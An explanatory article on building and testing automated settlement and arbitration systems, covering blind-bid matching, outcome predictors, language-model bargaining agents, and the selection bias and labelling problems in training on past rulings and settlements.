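# Automated negotiation and arbitration systems that learn from past cases: how to build them, test them and keep human review meaningful

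## What automated settlement and arbitration systems do

Automated negotiation and arbitration systems are computer programs that help people end a legal dispute without a trial. Some compare the two sides' figures and announce a deal when the figures meet. Others forecast how a judge or arbitrator would decide, exchange offers on behalf of one party, or draft a binding decision. They belong to a wider field called online dispute resolution. In *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy trace this field to the online commerce of the mid-1990s, when buyers and sellers who lived far apart had disputes over sums too small to take to court. Many of these programs follow rules that a person wrote. Others learn from a case history, the stored records of past disputes.

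Suppose a warehouse's new roof leaks in a storm and ruins stock worth $100,000. The warehouse owner (the claimant) wants that sum from the roofing contractor (the defendant), who blames a drain that the owner's staff had let clog. Both sides accept the amount, so a decision-maker would award either $100,000 or nothing.

The two can negotiate, trading offers directly or through their lawyers. They can try mediation, where a neutral person helps them look for a deal but has no power to impose one. If either process succeeds, they reach a settlement, in which the contractor pays an agreed sum, the owner drops the claim, and nobody rules on the dispute over the drain. Or they can go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker called an arbitrator decides the case. The parties choose or accept the arbitrator, often through a clause in their contract. The arbitrator's decision, called an award,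 binds them both much as a court judgment would.

### Four kinds of system

The simplest program for the roof dispute would match secret bids. Cybersettle, a New York company, processed its first online transaction in 1998, according to Claims Journal (2004). The law firm Pinsent Masons' *On-line mediator settles $12.5 million dispute* describes the procedure. The insurer enters three offers, each the most it would pay in that round. The claimant's lawyer enters three demands, each the least the client would take. The program compares the first offer with the first demand, then the second pair, then the third. Suppose the contractor's insurer enters $40,000, $52,000 and $62,000, and the owner's lawyer enters $90,000, $75,000 and $58,000. The first two offers are below the demands, but the third is above, so the claim settles at the midpoint of the third pair, $60,000.

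Neither side can see the other's figures, as Insurance Journal (2004) explained when a group of insurance liquidators adopted the service. Burchetta and Brofman add in the patent behind it, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, that the program permanently deletes any failed pair of bids, so a claimant can name a realistic figure without looking weak later. The patent also describes a looser rule under which the bids need not cross, and the claim settles at the midpoint if the offer is at least 70% of the demand. If the demand is $80,000, the threshold is $56,000, so an offer of $58,000 settles the claim at $69,000. The contractor then pays $11,000 more than it bid, so anyone who means a bid as an absolute limit needs to know which rule applies.

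By 2007 Cybersettle had handled over 160,000 transactions and more than $1 billion in settlements, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cybersettle launches new settlement system* (2007). The method suits disputes in which the only question is how much money changes hands. It would not help if the warehouse owner wanted the contractor to rebuild the roof, because it compares only amounts of money.

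The program does not learn from the claims it handles, although the patent does provide a table of past settlements, sorted by court or location, for users to consult before they bid. Some later bidding tools are less rigid. Smartsettle ONE's algorithms learn the two parties' bidding tactics and priorities during a negotiation, which is different from learning how thousands of earlier disputes ended. The final figure favours whoever makes more effort to settle. *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE* (Thiessen and Holt, 2017) presents this as a reward for good negotiating behaviour. The Law Gazette reported that, in the online money claims service of England and Wales, the tool settled a dispute of about £2,000 over fees for a counselling course. The parties agreed within an hour of first using it, after mediation by telephone had failed.

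An outcome predictor does the latter. In the roof dispute, it estimates how likely the owner is to win if the case goes to a ruling. To build one, a developer collects many finished disputes about building work and turns each into a row of data. The inputs are facts known before the ruling, such as the size of the claim, the type of defect and whether an independent expert inspected the roof. The target is what the model learns to predict, here whether the claimant won. Training starts with a formula whose numerical weights are arbitrary. The program predicts the results of the old cases, measures its error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating these steps many times. Given the facts of the roof dispute, the finished model returns a probability such as 0.60. No one has written a rule about drains; the weights encode patterns from the old cases, including some that nobody would defend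 if they saw them written down.

An early example was Split-Up, an Australian system that predicted how a court would divide a divorcing couple's property. China's internet courts, which opened in 2017 and 2018, offer litigants a risk report that draws on court data and similar cases, partly to encourage them to settle (Esteban de la Rosa and Zeleznikow, 2021, *Making Intelligent Online Dispute Resolution Tools available to Self-Represented Litigants*).

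Most public platforms of the 2010s used no such model. At the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, a user first answers questions in a decision tree, and fixed rules match the answers to legal information and template letters. If the dispute continues, the parties negotiate on a private platform, then a facilitator helps, and finally a tribunal member rules. Zeleznikow (2022), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, notes that a reader can see a bias in hand-written rules, whereas a trained model's bias may be hidden in its training cases. But hand-written rules give users little help in judging their odds. *Using ODR Platforms to Level the Playing Field* (2023) compares the first American court platforms to an usher, who can show people to their seats but cannot tell them whether sitting down is a good idea. An estimate of the likely result is perhaps the first thing a client wants from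 a lawyer, and people without lawyers don't get one.

A bargaining agent acts for one side. The owner gives it the facts and the lowest acceptable figure, and it writes to the contractor or the contractor's own agent, argues, makes concessions and agrees a settlement. Recent agents run on a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. Its ability to negotiate comes from that general training, so it can negotiate about a roof without having processed the file of any resolved roof dispute. A developer who wants it to use past cases has to supply them, either through further training or through retrieval, in which a search step finds similar disputes and adds their text to the model's input during the negotiation.

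The evidence on such agents comes mostly from commerce. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, describes a trial called Project Deal at the AI company Anthropic, where agents running on the company's Claude models traded employees' real belongings with no person approving each step. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. The paper also mentions a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. None of this involved a legal claim, but the Project Deal result ought to worry anyone who plans to use agents for one, because two warehouse owners with identical roofs and evidence might settle for different sums if one of them had weaker software.

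The fourth kind of system drafts an award. It uses the contract, the expert reports and both sides' arguments to propose a reasoned decision on whether bad workmanship or the clogged drain let the water in. A human arbitrator then changes, rejects or signs the draft. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator works this way. A drafting system needs a language model but, like a bargaining agent, can work with or without past cases. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite a test of another AI arbitration model that found no invented material and no incomplete answers. The model's developers ran that test and gave their paper a title urging readers to buy the model. An arbitrator who relies too heavily on a draft risks having the award set aside. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award because of overreliance on AI.

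### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

A forecast of the ruling matters even to people who settle without one. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) made this argument about divorce in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*. Probably fewer than 10% of American divorces at the time involved a dispute contested in court. The other couples bargained privately, but each spouse had some idea of what a judge would order if the talks failed, which gave them what the article calls "bargaining chips". If the law gave mothers custody in every contested case, no mother acting in her own interest would accept a deal that left her worse off than going to court. A change in that rule would therefore also affect private deals that no judge examined closely.

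In their example, a couple owns shares worth $10,000, a court would certainly split them equally, and each spouse would pay $1,000 to litigate. Going to court would leave each with $4,000. Neither will accept less than that, and they will probably settle at $5,000 each to save the fees. Now suppose the court would give all the shares to one spouse, with even odds for each. If neither minds risk, they bargain just as before, because a 50% chance of $10,000 is worth $5,000 on average.

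How much the law affects private negotiation in practice is less certain. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which draws on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, calls this effect "an open question". It hypothesizes that the effect depends on how claimants frame their claims, how lawyers take part, and whether claimants use networks of informed people. If that is right, a model of court rulings may poorly predict settlements between people who had no idea what a court would do.

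### The bargaining range

The warehouse owner has a 60% chance of winning $100,000 at a hearing, which would cost each side another $15,000. A ruling is therefore worth $60,000 to the owner on average, or $45,000 after costs. This is the owner's walk-away value, the least the owner would accept to settle. The contractor expects to lose $60,000 on average and spend $15,000 on costs, so its walk-away value, the most it would pay, is $75,000. Any settlement between $45,000 and $75,000 is better for both sides than a hearing. This is the bargaining range, and its midpoint is $60,000.

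Let *p* be the claimant's chance of winning, *J* the amount at stake, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ the further costs of the claimant and the defendant. The claimant's walk-away value is *pJ* − *C*₁, the defendant's is *pJ* + *C*₂, and the width of the range is *C*₁ + *C*₂. With $100,000 at stake, each one-point change in the predicted percentage chance of winning moves both limits and the midpoint by $1,000, while the width stays at $30,000.

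| Predicted chance that the claimant wins | Claimant's walk-away value | Defendant's walk-away value | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $25,000 | $55,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | $35,000 | $65,000 | $50,000 |
| 60% | $45,000 | $75,000 | $60,000 |
| 70% | $55,000 | $85,000 | $70,000 |
| 80% | $65,000 | $95,000 | $80,000 |

Many dispute-resolution tools show users a "BATNA", short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Esteban de la Rosa and Zeleznikow use the term for the likely outcome before a judge or arbitrator. A claimant's walk-away value, the lowest settlement worth accepting, is that outcome minus the cost of reaching it. Suppose the tool shows $60,000 and the hearing would cost the claimant $15,000. A claimant who treats $60,000 as the minimum will turn down a $50,000 offer, even though the hearing would probably leave them with $45,000.

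Only legal costs that the parties have not yet incurred affect the range of settlements they would accept. Shavell (2026) gives an example in which a victim is sure of a $100,000 award but faces $45,000 in costs before trial and $60,000 at trial. Paying both would leave the victim with a $5,000 loss. Once the victim has spent the first $45,000, though, going to trial brings in a net $40,000, so the threat to continue is credible. The injurer, who faces trial costs of $65,000, would pay up to $165,000 to avoid trial. The settlement range therefore changes as a case proceeds, and a system that ignores the stage of the case will get the range wrong.

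Splitting the difference can also favor the party with lower hearing costs. If the owner faced $25,000 in further costs and the contractor only $5,000, the range would run from $35,000 to $65,000 and the midpoint would drop to $50,000. The owner would lose $10,000 on the same evidence about the roof, which fits Mnookin and Kornhauser's observation that the party better able to bear the costs has the advantage. Rules on who pays also matter. If the loser covers both sides' costs, the original figures give a range of $48,000 to $78,000.

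These calculations treat a 60% chance of $100,000 as worth exactly $60,000. This assumption is called risk neutrality, and Shavell (2003) adopts it in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* unless he notes otherwise. But people are often risk-averse. If losing would close the warehouse, the owner might accept $35,000 to avoid the risk. That makes a settlement easier to reach, but probably a worse one for the owner if the contractor guesses that the owner would accept less.

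The two sides may also disagree about the odds. Suppose the owner puts the chance of winning at 80% and the contractor puts it at 40%. The owner wants at least $65,000 and the contractor will pay at most $55,000, so there is no settlement range. In this dispute, that happens whenever the owner's estimate exceeds the contractor's by more than 30 percentage points, because the disagreement then outweighs the combined costs of a hearing. Litigants are said to usually overestimate their own chances, so a forecast that both sides trust could help considerably, though it would not guarantee a deal. *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Friedman and Wittman, 2003) models disputes in which each side holds private information. In that model, trials can occur even when the defendant's information points to a higher judgment than the plaintiff's does, because each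 side may hold out for a better share of the settlement range.

A wrong forecast that both sides trust can harm one of them without its knowledge. Suppose the model's forecast is 60% and the true chance is 40%. The parties settle at $60,000, but the contractor should have paid at most $55,000. With these costs, an error of more than 15 percentage points in either direction puts the proposed midpoint outside the true range, and one party would have done better on average at a hearing. That party is unlikely to find out, because a settled case produces no ruling to test the forecast against.

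## Choosing the outcome to learn and assembling past cases

Since a settled case produces no ruling, a developer training a model on past disputes must decide what to treat as the outcome. Suppose the roof dispute is over and its file has been added to a case history. The contractor's insurer offered $45,000 and the warehouse owner refused. The insurer then offered $58,000, the owner accepted, and nobody ruled on the drain. The file records the settlement amount, the fact that the parties settled, and the owner's reply to each offer. The developer can choose any of these as the target the model learns to predict, or the ruling in disputes that have one.

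### What each target measures

The natural target for an outcome predictor is the decision a judge or arbitrator would make, because the parties need an estimate of it to work out their walk-away values. But a model trained on past rulings learns the habits of the people who made them along with the law. Zambrano (2025) tested this in *The Judge Variable*, using 18,937 French appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for the judge to consider without saying how to weigh them. Zambrano trained some models on one judge's rulings each and a general model on many judges' rulings. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses, of 92.85%, but what a model learned about one judge did not carry over to others. The general model reached 82.63%, although it was trained on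 20 to 100 times as many rulings.

Zambrano chose child custody because it gives judges a lot of freedom, and the effect is probably smaller elsewhere. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues studied 102,721 American civil cases in seven areas of law in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026). Adding the identities of the judge and law firms improved their forecasts only slightly when the model already had the documents and the results of similar cases.

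A model trained on settled amounts learns the effects of bargaining power as well as legal merit. As the roof dispute showed, the side with the lower hearing costs can get a better deal on the same evidence. A model trained only on final amounts cannot distinguish a weak claim from a strong claim brought by someone with little bargaining power. The difference may not matter to an insurer estimating how much money to set aside, but it should matter a great deal to a mediator who shows both sides the model's figure as a reasonable settlement.

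Whether the parties settled is a useful outcome to predict for a court planning its hearings or a mediation service deciding where to send its staff, but it does not show who would have won. For each document in a case, Lera and colleagues' model forecast the chances of a win for the claimant, a loss and a settlement. About a quarter of the documents with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third where the forecast was least certain. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because the chance of settlement was itself part of the forecast.

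A model trained on acceptance, recorded as a yes or no for each offer, learns to predict who will give in. An owner with a bank loan due on Friday may take $45,000 when a richer owner with the same roof claim would refuse it. Anyone building a bargaining agent for an insurer will be tempted to use this target, because the agent can then search for the lowest offer a claimant is likely to take, which in practice means finding the claimants who need money soon. The target also requires a record of refused offers. Many files keep only the final figure, which was accepted, and a model trained on those files would predict that every offer is accepted.

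None of these outcomes shows what was fair. Medical negligence illustrates this clearly because experts can compare a payment with what happened to the patient. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* describes payment as a legal and financial outcome with only a weak link to error. Many claims involving an error close without payment, and some claims are paid although no one has identified an error. Rulings have a similar problem. Cohen, Dahan and Rule point out in *Conflict Analytics* that predictions from past decisions tie future decisions to the status quo, which does harm if the status quo was unfair or if people's values have since changed.

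The developers of Split-Up, the Australian divorce system, tried to deal with this by hand. Doctoral students turned the free text of 103 unreported judgments into a database. According to Zeleznikow, the team removed cases whose results it considered unfair, and also rejected cases that stopped the neural network from learning. Judges of the court later told the team that the rejected cases came from a "rogue judge" who often contradicted the others. Dropping that judge's cases made the system a worse guide for a couple whose case went to that judge, though probably a better guide to what most judges would order. The target became what the court ordered when the result looked reasonable to the developers, which may be a better basis for advice, but only if the users know about it.

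### Which disputes reach a ruling

Developers often choose rulings as the outcome to learn because courts publish them. But courts rule only on disputes that the parties failed to settle, and these may differ from the rest, which creates a distortion called a selection effect. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives the best-known account of this effect, and *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains how Priest and Klein's model works and how it has fared.

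Priest and Klein place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. The worse the roofing work, the further right the dispute lies. The legal standard is a point on that line, and claimants win every dispute to its right and lose those to its left. Both sides know where the standard is but can only estimate where their dispute lies. Their errors are independent and normally distributed. Each side then uses its estimate to work out the claimant's chance of winning.

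Let *p*₁ be the claimant's estimate of that chance and *p*₂ the defendant's. Let *C* be the two sides' combined cost of a hearing, *S* their combined cost of settling, and *J* the amount at stake. The dispute goes to a ruling when

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > (*C* − *S*) / *J*.

In the roof dispute, if settling costs nothing, the threshold is the 30-point gap at which the bargaining range disappeared earlier.

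The selection effect comes from the shape of the bell curve. Suppose the owner's estimate puts the dispute right on the legal standard, and the contractor's estimate puts it one standard deviation (a typical error) to the left. The owner then sees a 50% chance of winning, while the contractor gives the owner a 16% chance. The 34-point gap exceeds the threshold, so they go to a hearing. Now suppose the owner's estimate is two standard deviations to the left of the legal standard and the contractor's is three. They disagree about the facts by as much as before, but they put the owner's chances at about 2% and 0.1%. The gap is only about two points, so they settle.

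So clear disputes settle and close ones reach a ruling. Close disputes fall on both sides of the standard in roughly equal numbers, which leads to the prediction that claimants will win about half of decided cases, however strong the typical claim is. Strictly, the prediction is that the share claimants win approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink toward zero and fewer disputes reach a ruling.

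The prediction that claimants will win about half of the disputes that don't settle assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk, have equal amounts at stake, and settle whenever a bargaining range exists. If losing would also damage the contractor's reputation, the contractor will settle the close disputes and fight only those it expects to win, so claimants will win fewer than half.

Later theorists dropped the assumption that both sides are equally well informed. The contractor may know that its crew skipped a step, while the owner can only guess. If the owner makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, contractors who know they are at fault tend to pay, and the others go to a hearing. Claimants then win less often than they would if every dispute went to a ruling, and their win rate does not tend toward 50%. Shavell proved in 1996 that any win rate is possible in a model of this type.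 Gelbach (2013) expressed several rival models in one common form. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, read that work as showing that almost any result can fit the Priest–Klein model under some choice of values. A developer therefore cannot infer the strength of settled cases from the win rate in decided ones.

Priest and Klein also overestimated how close real courts are to the limit. They saw that about 1% of American cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99% settled, but judges dispose of many cases without a trial. *The Visible Trial* finds that under 2% of civil cases filed in American federal courts from 1980 to 2019 went to trial, but that the courts took an active part in resolving a majority of claims. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds and note that it is often 20% or lower in other countries.

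Some disputes also don't have two sides who bargain. Lera and colleagues found that their most predictable cases often ended in a court decision, although the Priest–Klein model predicts that such cases will settle. They suggest that many of these defendants never contested the claim, so the court ruled by default. If so, routine debt rulings would include many easy wins for creditors, and a model trained on them might badly overestimate a creditor's chance against someone who answers the claim.

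### Evidence for and against selection

The most direct test compares settled and decided disputes on something other than their result. Studdert and Mello asked medical experts to review the files of both settled and decided malpractice claims. Klerman and Lee report that 10% of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not, so defendants tended to settle the stronger claims.

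Tests of the 50% prediction have been less conclusive. Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, found strong evidence for the model. Claimants won close to half of tried cases where few cases went to trial, but their win rate was far from 50% where trials were more common. Chang and Hubbard found a similar tendency in about half a million observations from Taiwan, where fewer than a quarter of cases settle. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, could fit the model to four of the six types of case they examined. But most studies that test only whether claimants win half of tried cases find that they do not. In Japanese litigation over deaths in car crashes, for example, claimants won about 80% of tried cases.

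Lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx, New York, who work for a share of their client's winnings must file a "closing statement" with the court whenever a claim ends, even if it ended privately and the client received nothing. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) uses the statements for 292,689 claims from 2004 to 2013. About 84% settled, 13% ended when the client gave up, and 1.3% ended in a decision. Claimants won only 29% of the decided cases, but the average decided case, counting losses as zero, still brought in $92,534, compared with $89,168 for the average settlement.

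Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, take this as a sign that selection effects may be small or nonexistent in these data, but they also show that the standard selection models can explain the same figures. For example, if claimants know more in some disputes and defendants know more in others, the two distortions could cancel out in the average.

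The general claim that decided disputes are not a random sample is well supported, with New York as a possible exception. The 50% figure is too unreliable to use as a correction. Rulings still carry some information about the disputes behind them. Siegelman and Donohue studied employment discrimination suits and expected recessions to bring weaker claims, because dismissed workers have more trouble finding new jobs and are more likely to sue. The win rate at trial did fall in recessions.

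### How far a model can be wrong

Consider 1,000 disputes like the one about the roof. The parties settle 900, and arbitrators decide the other 100. Claimants win 50 of the decided cases. Suppose we also knew that they would have won 720 (80%) of the settled ones. If every dispute had gone to a hearing, claimants would have won 770, or 77%. A model trained on the 100 rulings would learn a claimant win rate of 50%.

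With the same stakes and costs as before, the model's estimate of a 50% chance of winning gives a midpoint of $50,000. At the actual chance of 77%, the bargaining range is $62,000 to $92,000. An owner who accepts $50,000 therefore gets $12,000 less than a hearing would bring on average, after costs.

The 50% figure is too low for an owner who has just filed a claim and knows nothing else about where the dispute falls among the 1,000. It is the right average for an arbitrator, who sees only the disputes that failed to settle. A model that is sound for drafting awards can therefore mislead parties who use it to negotiate.

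In practice, nobody observes the 720, so we can tell very little about the whole group from the rulings alone. The claimants' overall win rate could be anywhere from 5%, if they would have lost all 900 settled disputes, to 95%, if they would have won them all.

A real example comes from medieval England, where victims prosecuted most crimes themselves and could settle with the accused. From 1239, judges usually sent the accused to a jury even after a settlement. The jurors were local people who already knew of the events, so they could give a verdict without the victim's help. Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, found that juries declared the accused guilty as charged in 82% of 60 settled cases but only 37% of 123 contested ones. (Klerman and Lee's review reverses these percentages.) A model trained only on the contested cases would learn a guilty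 rate of 37%, while the combined rate was about 52%.

These figures are also imperfect, because many settled cases have no surviving verdict and jurors may have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman argues that the difference remains large under the most plausible assumptions about the missing verdicts.

### Combining rulings with negotiated outcomes

Cohen and colleagues propose training models on negotiated agreements as well as rulings. Most disputes end in negotiation, so they argue that a model trained only on rulings learns from a small and unrepresentative share of disputes and will make inaccurate predictions. Given a new dispute, the system they propose would find the most similar past disputes and adapt the agreements that ended them. Comparing agreements with rulings might also show whether some groups settle for less than others.

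One example is New York's online arbitration system for disputes between medical providers and car insurers over treatment bills, run by the American Arbitration Association. Some disputes end in conciliation, and an arbitrator decides the rest in hearings of 15 to 30 minutes. Disputes take three to five months to resolve, whereas they took three to five years in the courts. The same types of dispute recur and the platform stores them in the same structure, so a developer could compare the negotiated and decided ones fairly easily.

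The argument is right about coverage, but it does not solve the problem in the worked example. Adding the 900 settlements would show a developer what the parties agreed to pay, but not that claimants would have won 80% of those disputes. A payment of $58,000 could come from a strong claim and an owner who was short of cash, or from a middling claim and a patient owner.

Developers should also record awards and settlements separately, because they measure different things. An award in the roof dispute is either $100,000 or nothing, whereas a settlement can be any amount in between. In the New York closing statements, the averages for settlements and decisions are nearly equal, but the median settlement was $12,000 and the median decision was zero. A model that predicts the average would give similar figures for both groups, while one that predicts the median would give very different figures.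 It is safer to keep both kinds of outcome and train a separate model on each, so that one forecasts the ruling and the other the likely settlement. A large gap between the two forecasts is worth investigating.

### Gaps in the record

Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. Even the New York closing statements are secret. Helland and colleagues needed an order from a presiding judge, which came with severe restrictions. They received scanned forms and a database into which court staff had typed only some of the forms' entries. The database lacked the expenses and the division of the money between lawyer and client, so the team read a random sample of 100 forms by hand. In Taiwan, parties who want to keep their terms private can settle out of court, after which the claimant withdraws the case. Chang and Hubbard warn that a withdrawal may therefore mean either that the parties settled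 or that the claimant realized the case was hopeless. An insurer can avoid these problems by using its own files, but a model trained on them learns how one insurer bargains.

Claims that people drop are easy to mistake for settlements. A widely cited study of two federal courts used docket sheets, the courts' lists of what happened in each case, and classed fewer than 1% of cases as abandoned. Helland and colleagues consider that unrealistically low. In their own data, clients gave up 22% of the claims that never became lawsuits and 6% of those that did. Counting the dropped claims as settled would raise the New York settlement rate from 84% to over 98%. It would also mix much weaker claims with the settled ones. In Klerman's medieval cases, juries found the accused innocent in 74% of the prosecutions that victims dropped without settling.

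Records of past cases leave out injuries for which nobody brought a claim. Only a minority of patients injured by negligent care file one, according to the study of surgical payments mentioned above. The New York forms cover only people who hired a lawyer. A type of injury can therefore look rare or cheap in the records because its victims did not complain.

Many agreements also include things other than money. If the contractor pays $20,000 and rebuilds the roof, a database that records only the payment will understate what the owner received. A developer can estimate the value of the new roof, but the contractor's cost may be quite different from the owner's benefit. The record should keep the promise in words, alongside any estimate of its value and the name of the person who estimated it.

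Settlements rarely come with reasons. The file shows that the owner accepted $58,000, but not whether that was because the evidence about the drain looked bad or because the loan was due. A model can still find patterns in the amounts, but nobody can check whether those patterns reflect factors that ought to count. Rulings usually do give reasons, but the judge writes them after choosing a result and may include only the facts that support it.

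Finally, a person or a model has to read the documents and decide how each case ended. Lera and colleagues used a language model, which answered a fixed set of questions about every document. They counted a case as settled only where the record identified it as a settlement. Parties often settle privately and then ask the court to dismiss the case, so those settlements appear in the data as losses for the claimant. By contrast, *ClassActionPrediction* (2022), a collection of American class actions for testing prediction models, labels all 5,234 of its settled cases as wins for the claimant.

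The choice of how to count settlements can matter more than anything else. In Lera and colleagues' data, claimants won 22% of cases, lost 44% and settled 34%. The win rate would be 56% if settlements counted as wins and 22% if they counted as losses. Neither label is right for a token payment to end a nuisance claim or for a full payment the defendant made to avoid publicity.

### What each case record should contain

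The New York closing statement is a good starting point. It asks which court had the case, how the claim ended, how much the defendant paid, who received what, and what the expenses were. It even shows repayments to companies that lent the claimant money during the case. A developer who can design the record from the start should include:

- an identifier that links all the files from one dispute;
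- the type of claim, the law that applies and the amount in dispute;
- the facts and evidence, with the date on which each side had them, so that nobody later trains a model on facts that came to light only with the ruling;
- each side's costs so far and expected further costs, at each stage;
- whether each side had a lawyer, an insurer or a lender behind it;
- every offer and demand, with its date, its terms and the reply, including the refusals;
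- how the dispute ended, with separate codes for a contested ruling, a ruling by default, a settlement, an abandoned claim, a withdrawal for unknown reasons and a dispute that is still open;
- the amount promised, the amount paid and any terms other than money;
- the judge or arbitrator, or a code for that person where privacy law requires one, and the reasons for the decision;
- the source of the outcome label, such as a party's form, a docket entry, a human reader or a language model, with the passage that supports it;
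- any limits on who may see or use the record.

"Unknown" should be an allowed answer everywhere. Helland and colleagues found some forms that reported an abandoned claim with a payment, and others that reported a settlement of zero. They classed both as unknown, which is better than guessing. Keeping the records of disputes with no usable outcome also matters, because the facts of a settled case can help correct for selection bias even when the settlement amount is secret.

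### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Reweighting gives more influence to decided cases that resemble the many settled ones. Suppose that in the 1,000 disputes, the claimant's chance of winning depends only on whether an independent expert's report supports the claimant. The claimant wins 90% of the time if it does and 40% if it doesn't, whether or not the dispute would normally have settled.

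| Expert's report | Decided | Settled | All disputes | Claimant's chance at a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claimant | 20 | 720 | 740 | 90% |
| Does not | 80 | 180 | 260 | 40% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | |

These numbers match the earlier example. Claimants win 18 + 32 = 50 of the decided cases and would win 648 + 72 = 720 of the settled ones. To reweight, the developer divides the number of all disputes in each row by the number decided. Each decided case with a favorable report counts as 740 / 20 = 37 cases, and each of the others as 260 / 80 = 3.25. The 18 and 32 wins become 666 and 104, or 770 out of 1,000 disputes, so the estimate rises from 50% to the correct 77%.

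A model that receives the expert's report as input can learn the 90% and the 40% directly from the rulings, without weights. The weights help when a developer wants the average for all disputes, or when the model is too simple to use the report properly.

Both methods work only if settled and decided disputes with the same recorded facts have the same chance of success. Private information breaks that assumption. For example, some contractors might find an internal email admitting fault and settle quickly. If claimants would therefore have won 95% of the settled disputes with favorable reports, the true overall rate would be about 81%, but the weights would still give 77% because no record mentions the email.

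Reweighting also needs some decided cases of every kind. If all 740 disputes with favorable reports had settled, there would be no decided cases of that kind to weight. Even with 20 decided, one different decision among them would move the estimate by 3.7 percentage points. A standard formula, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, suggests that the 100 weighted cases give about as much precision as 35 unweighted ones.

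Weights cannot add claims that nobody filed, correct a settlement that someone coded as a loss, or make an unfair outcome fair. To fill in the missing rulings, a developer can pay experienced arbitrators to decide a random sample of settled files, which is closer to what Studdert and Mello did. If the true rate were 80%, a sample of 100 would usually come within about eight points of it. The arbitrators would have only the paper file and could not question witnesses, so their decisions might differ from what a full hearing would have produced.

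## Training a model to predict how a dispute ends

Once every past case has a recorded outcome, a developer can forecast how a new dispute will end in three main ways. The simplest is to look up how similar cases ended. Another is to train a classifier, a model that learns from all the past cases which facts predict which outcome. The newest is to give a language model a few similar cases and ask it for a forecast.

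### Looking up similar cases

For the roof dispute, the program uses a language model to turn the file into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for every past case and picks out those with the closest lists, say ten. If owners won seven of those ten, the program forecasts a 70% chance that the owner will win.

Using ten cases is a compromise. With so few, the 70% win rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, enough to move the midpoint of the roof dispute's bargaining range by $14,000. A thousand cases would cut the error to under 1.5 points, but most of them would have little to do with leaking roofs. Lera and colleagues calculated the claimants' win rate among the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that had ended before the new one began. They then gave a second model all three rates, along with other facts about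 the dispute. Of that model's 98 inputs, the five that affected its forecasts most were all win rates in similar cases.

The method's weak point is how it measures similarity. Two files about storm damage to warehouse roofs may match almost word for word, except that one contract makes the owner responsible for clearing the drains. A lawyer would call that clause decisive, but it might barely change the embedding.

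### Training a classifier

A classifier can learn that the drainage clause matters if someone has recorded it and it decided the outcome of enough past cases. Developers often use boosted decision trees when each case is a row of features. The first tree sorts past cases by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether an independent expert inspected the roof, and gives each resulting group a score that moves the forecast toward that group's usual outcome. The program then builds a second tree to correct the remaining errors, and so on, often for hundreds of trees. Lera and colleagues used 500 rounds, with trees at most three questions deep.

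To forecast the outcome of a new dispute, the program adds up the scores. Suppose a favorable expert's report adds 0.7, a gap in the owner's drain-cleaning records subtracts 0.4, and the age of the roof adds 0.1. The total, *s*, is 0.4, and the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)) turns it into a probability of about 0.60.

Split-Up, the Australian divorce system, shows how developers coped with having very few cases. Zeleznikow and Stranieri recount in *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system* that a judge of the Family Court of Australia asked for the system in 1991. The law listed the factors a judge should consider but gave no guidance on how to weigh them, so the developers wanted to learn the weights from past judgments. They began with about 400 judgments and kept the 103 that concerned only property.

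Experts had named 94 relevant factors. In *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law*, Stranieri and Zeleznikow (2000) estimated that learning from so many factors at once would take tens of thousands of cases. They divided the problem into 35 smaller ones and used the answers to some as inputs to others. Neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of adjustable weights, learned to solve 20 of these from the cases, and experts supplied rules for the other 15. The last network took only three inputs: the spouses' relative contributions, their relative future needs and the couple's wealth. If the husband had contributed much more than the wife, their future needs were similar and their wealth was average, Split-Up would give him 65% of the property.

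Some of its answers were very different from lawyers' answers. The developers thought the most likely cause of most of these differences was the small number of cases. According to Zeleznikow, a later Australian tool called Amica emulates its design.

### The eBay study

By 2020 the online marketplace eBay was handling over 60 million disputes a year, mostly about items that never arrived or did not match their description. Tsurel, Doron and colleagues (2020), in *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction*, trained classifiers on 72,023 disputes from 2010 to 2019 in which an eBay arbitrator had ruled for the buyer or the seller. They left out settlements, partial refunds, withdrawn complaints and rulings against someone who had not replied. The model therefore predicts who will win if an arbitrator has to choose, but not whether a dispute will end some other way, such as in a settlement.

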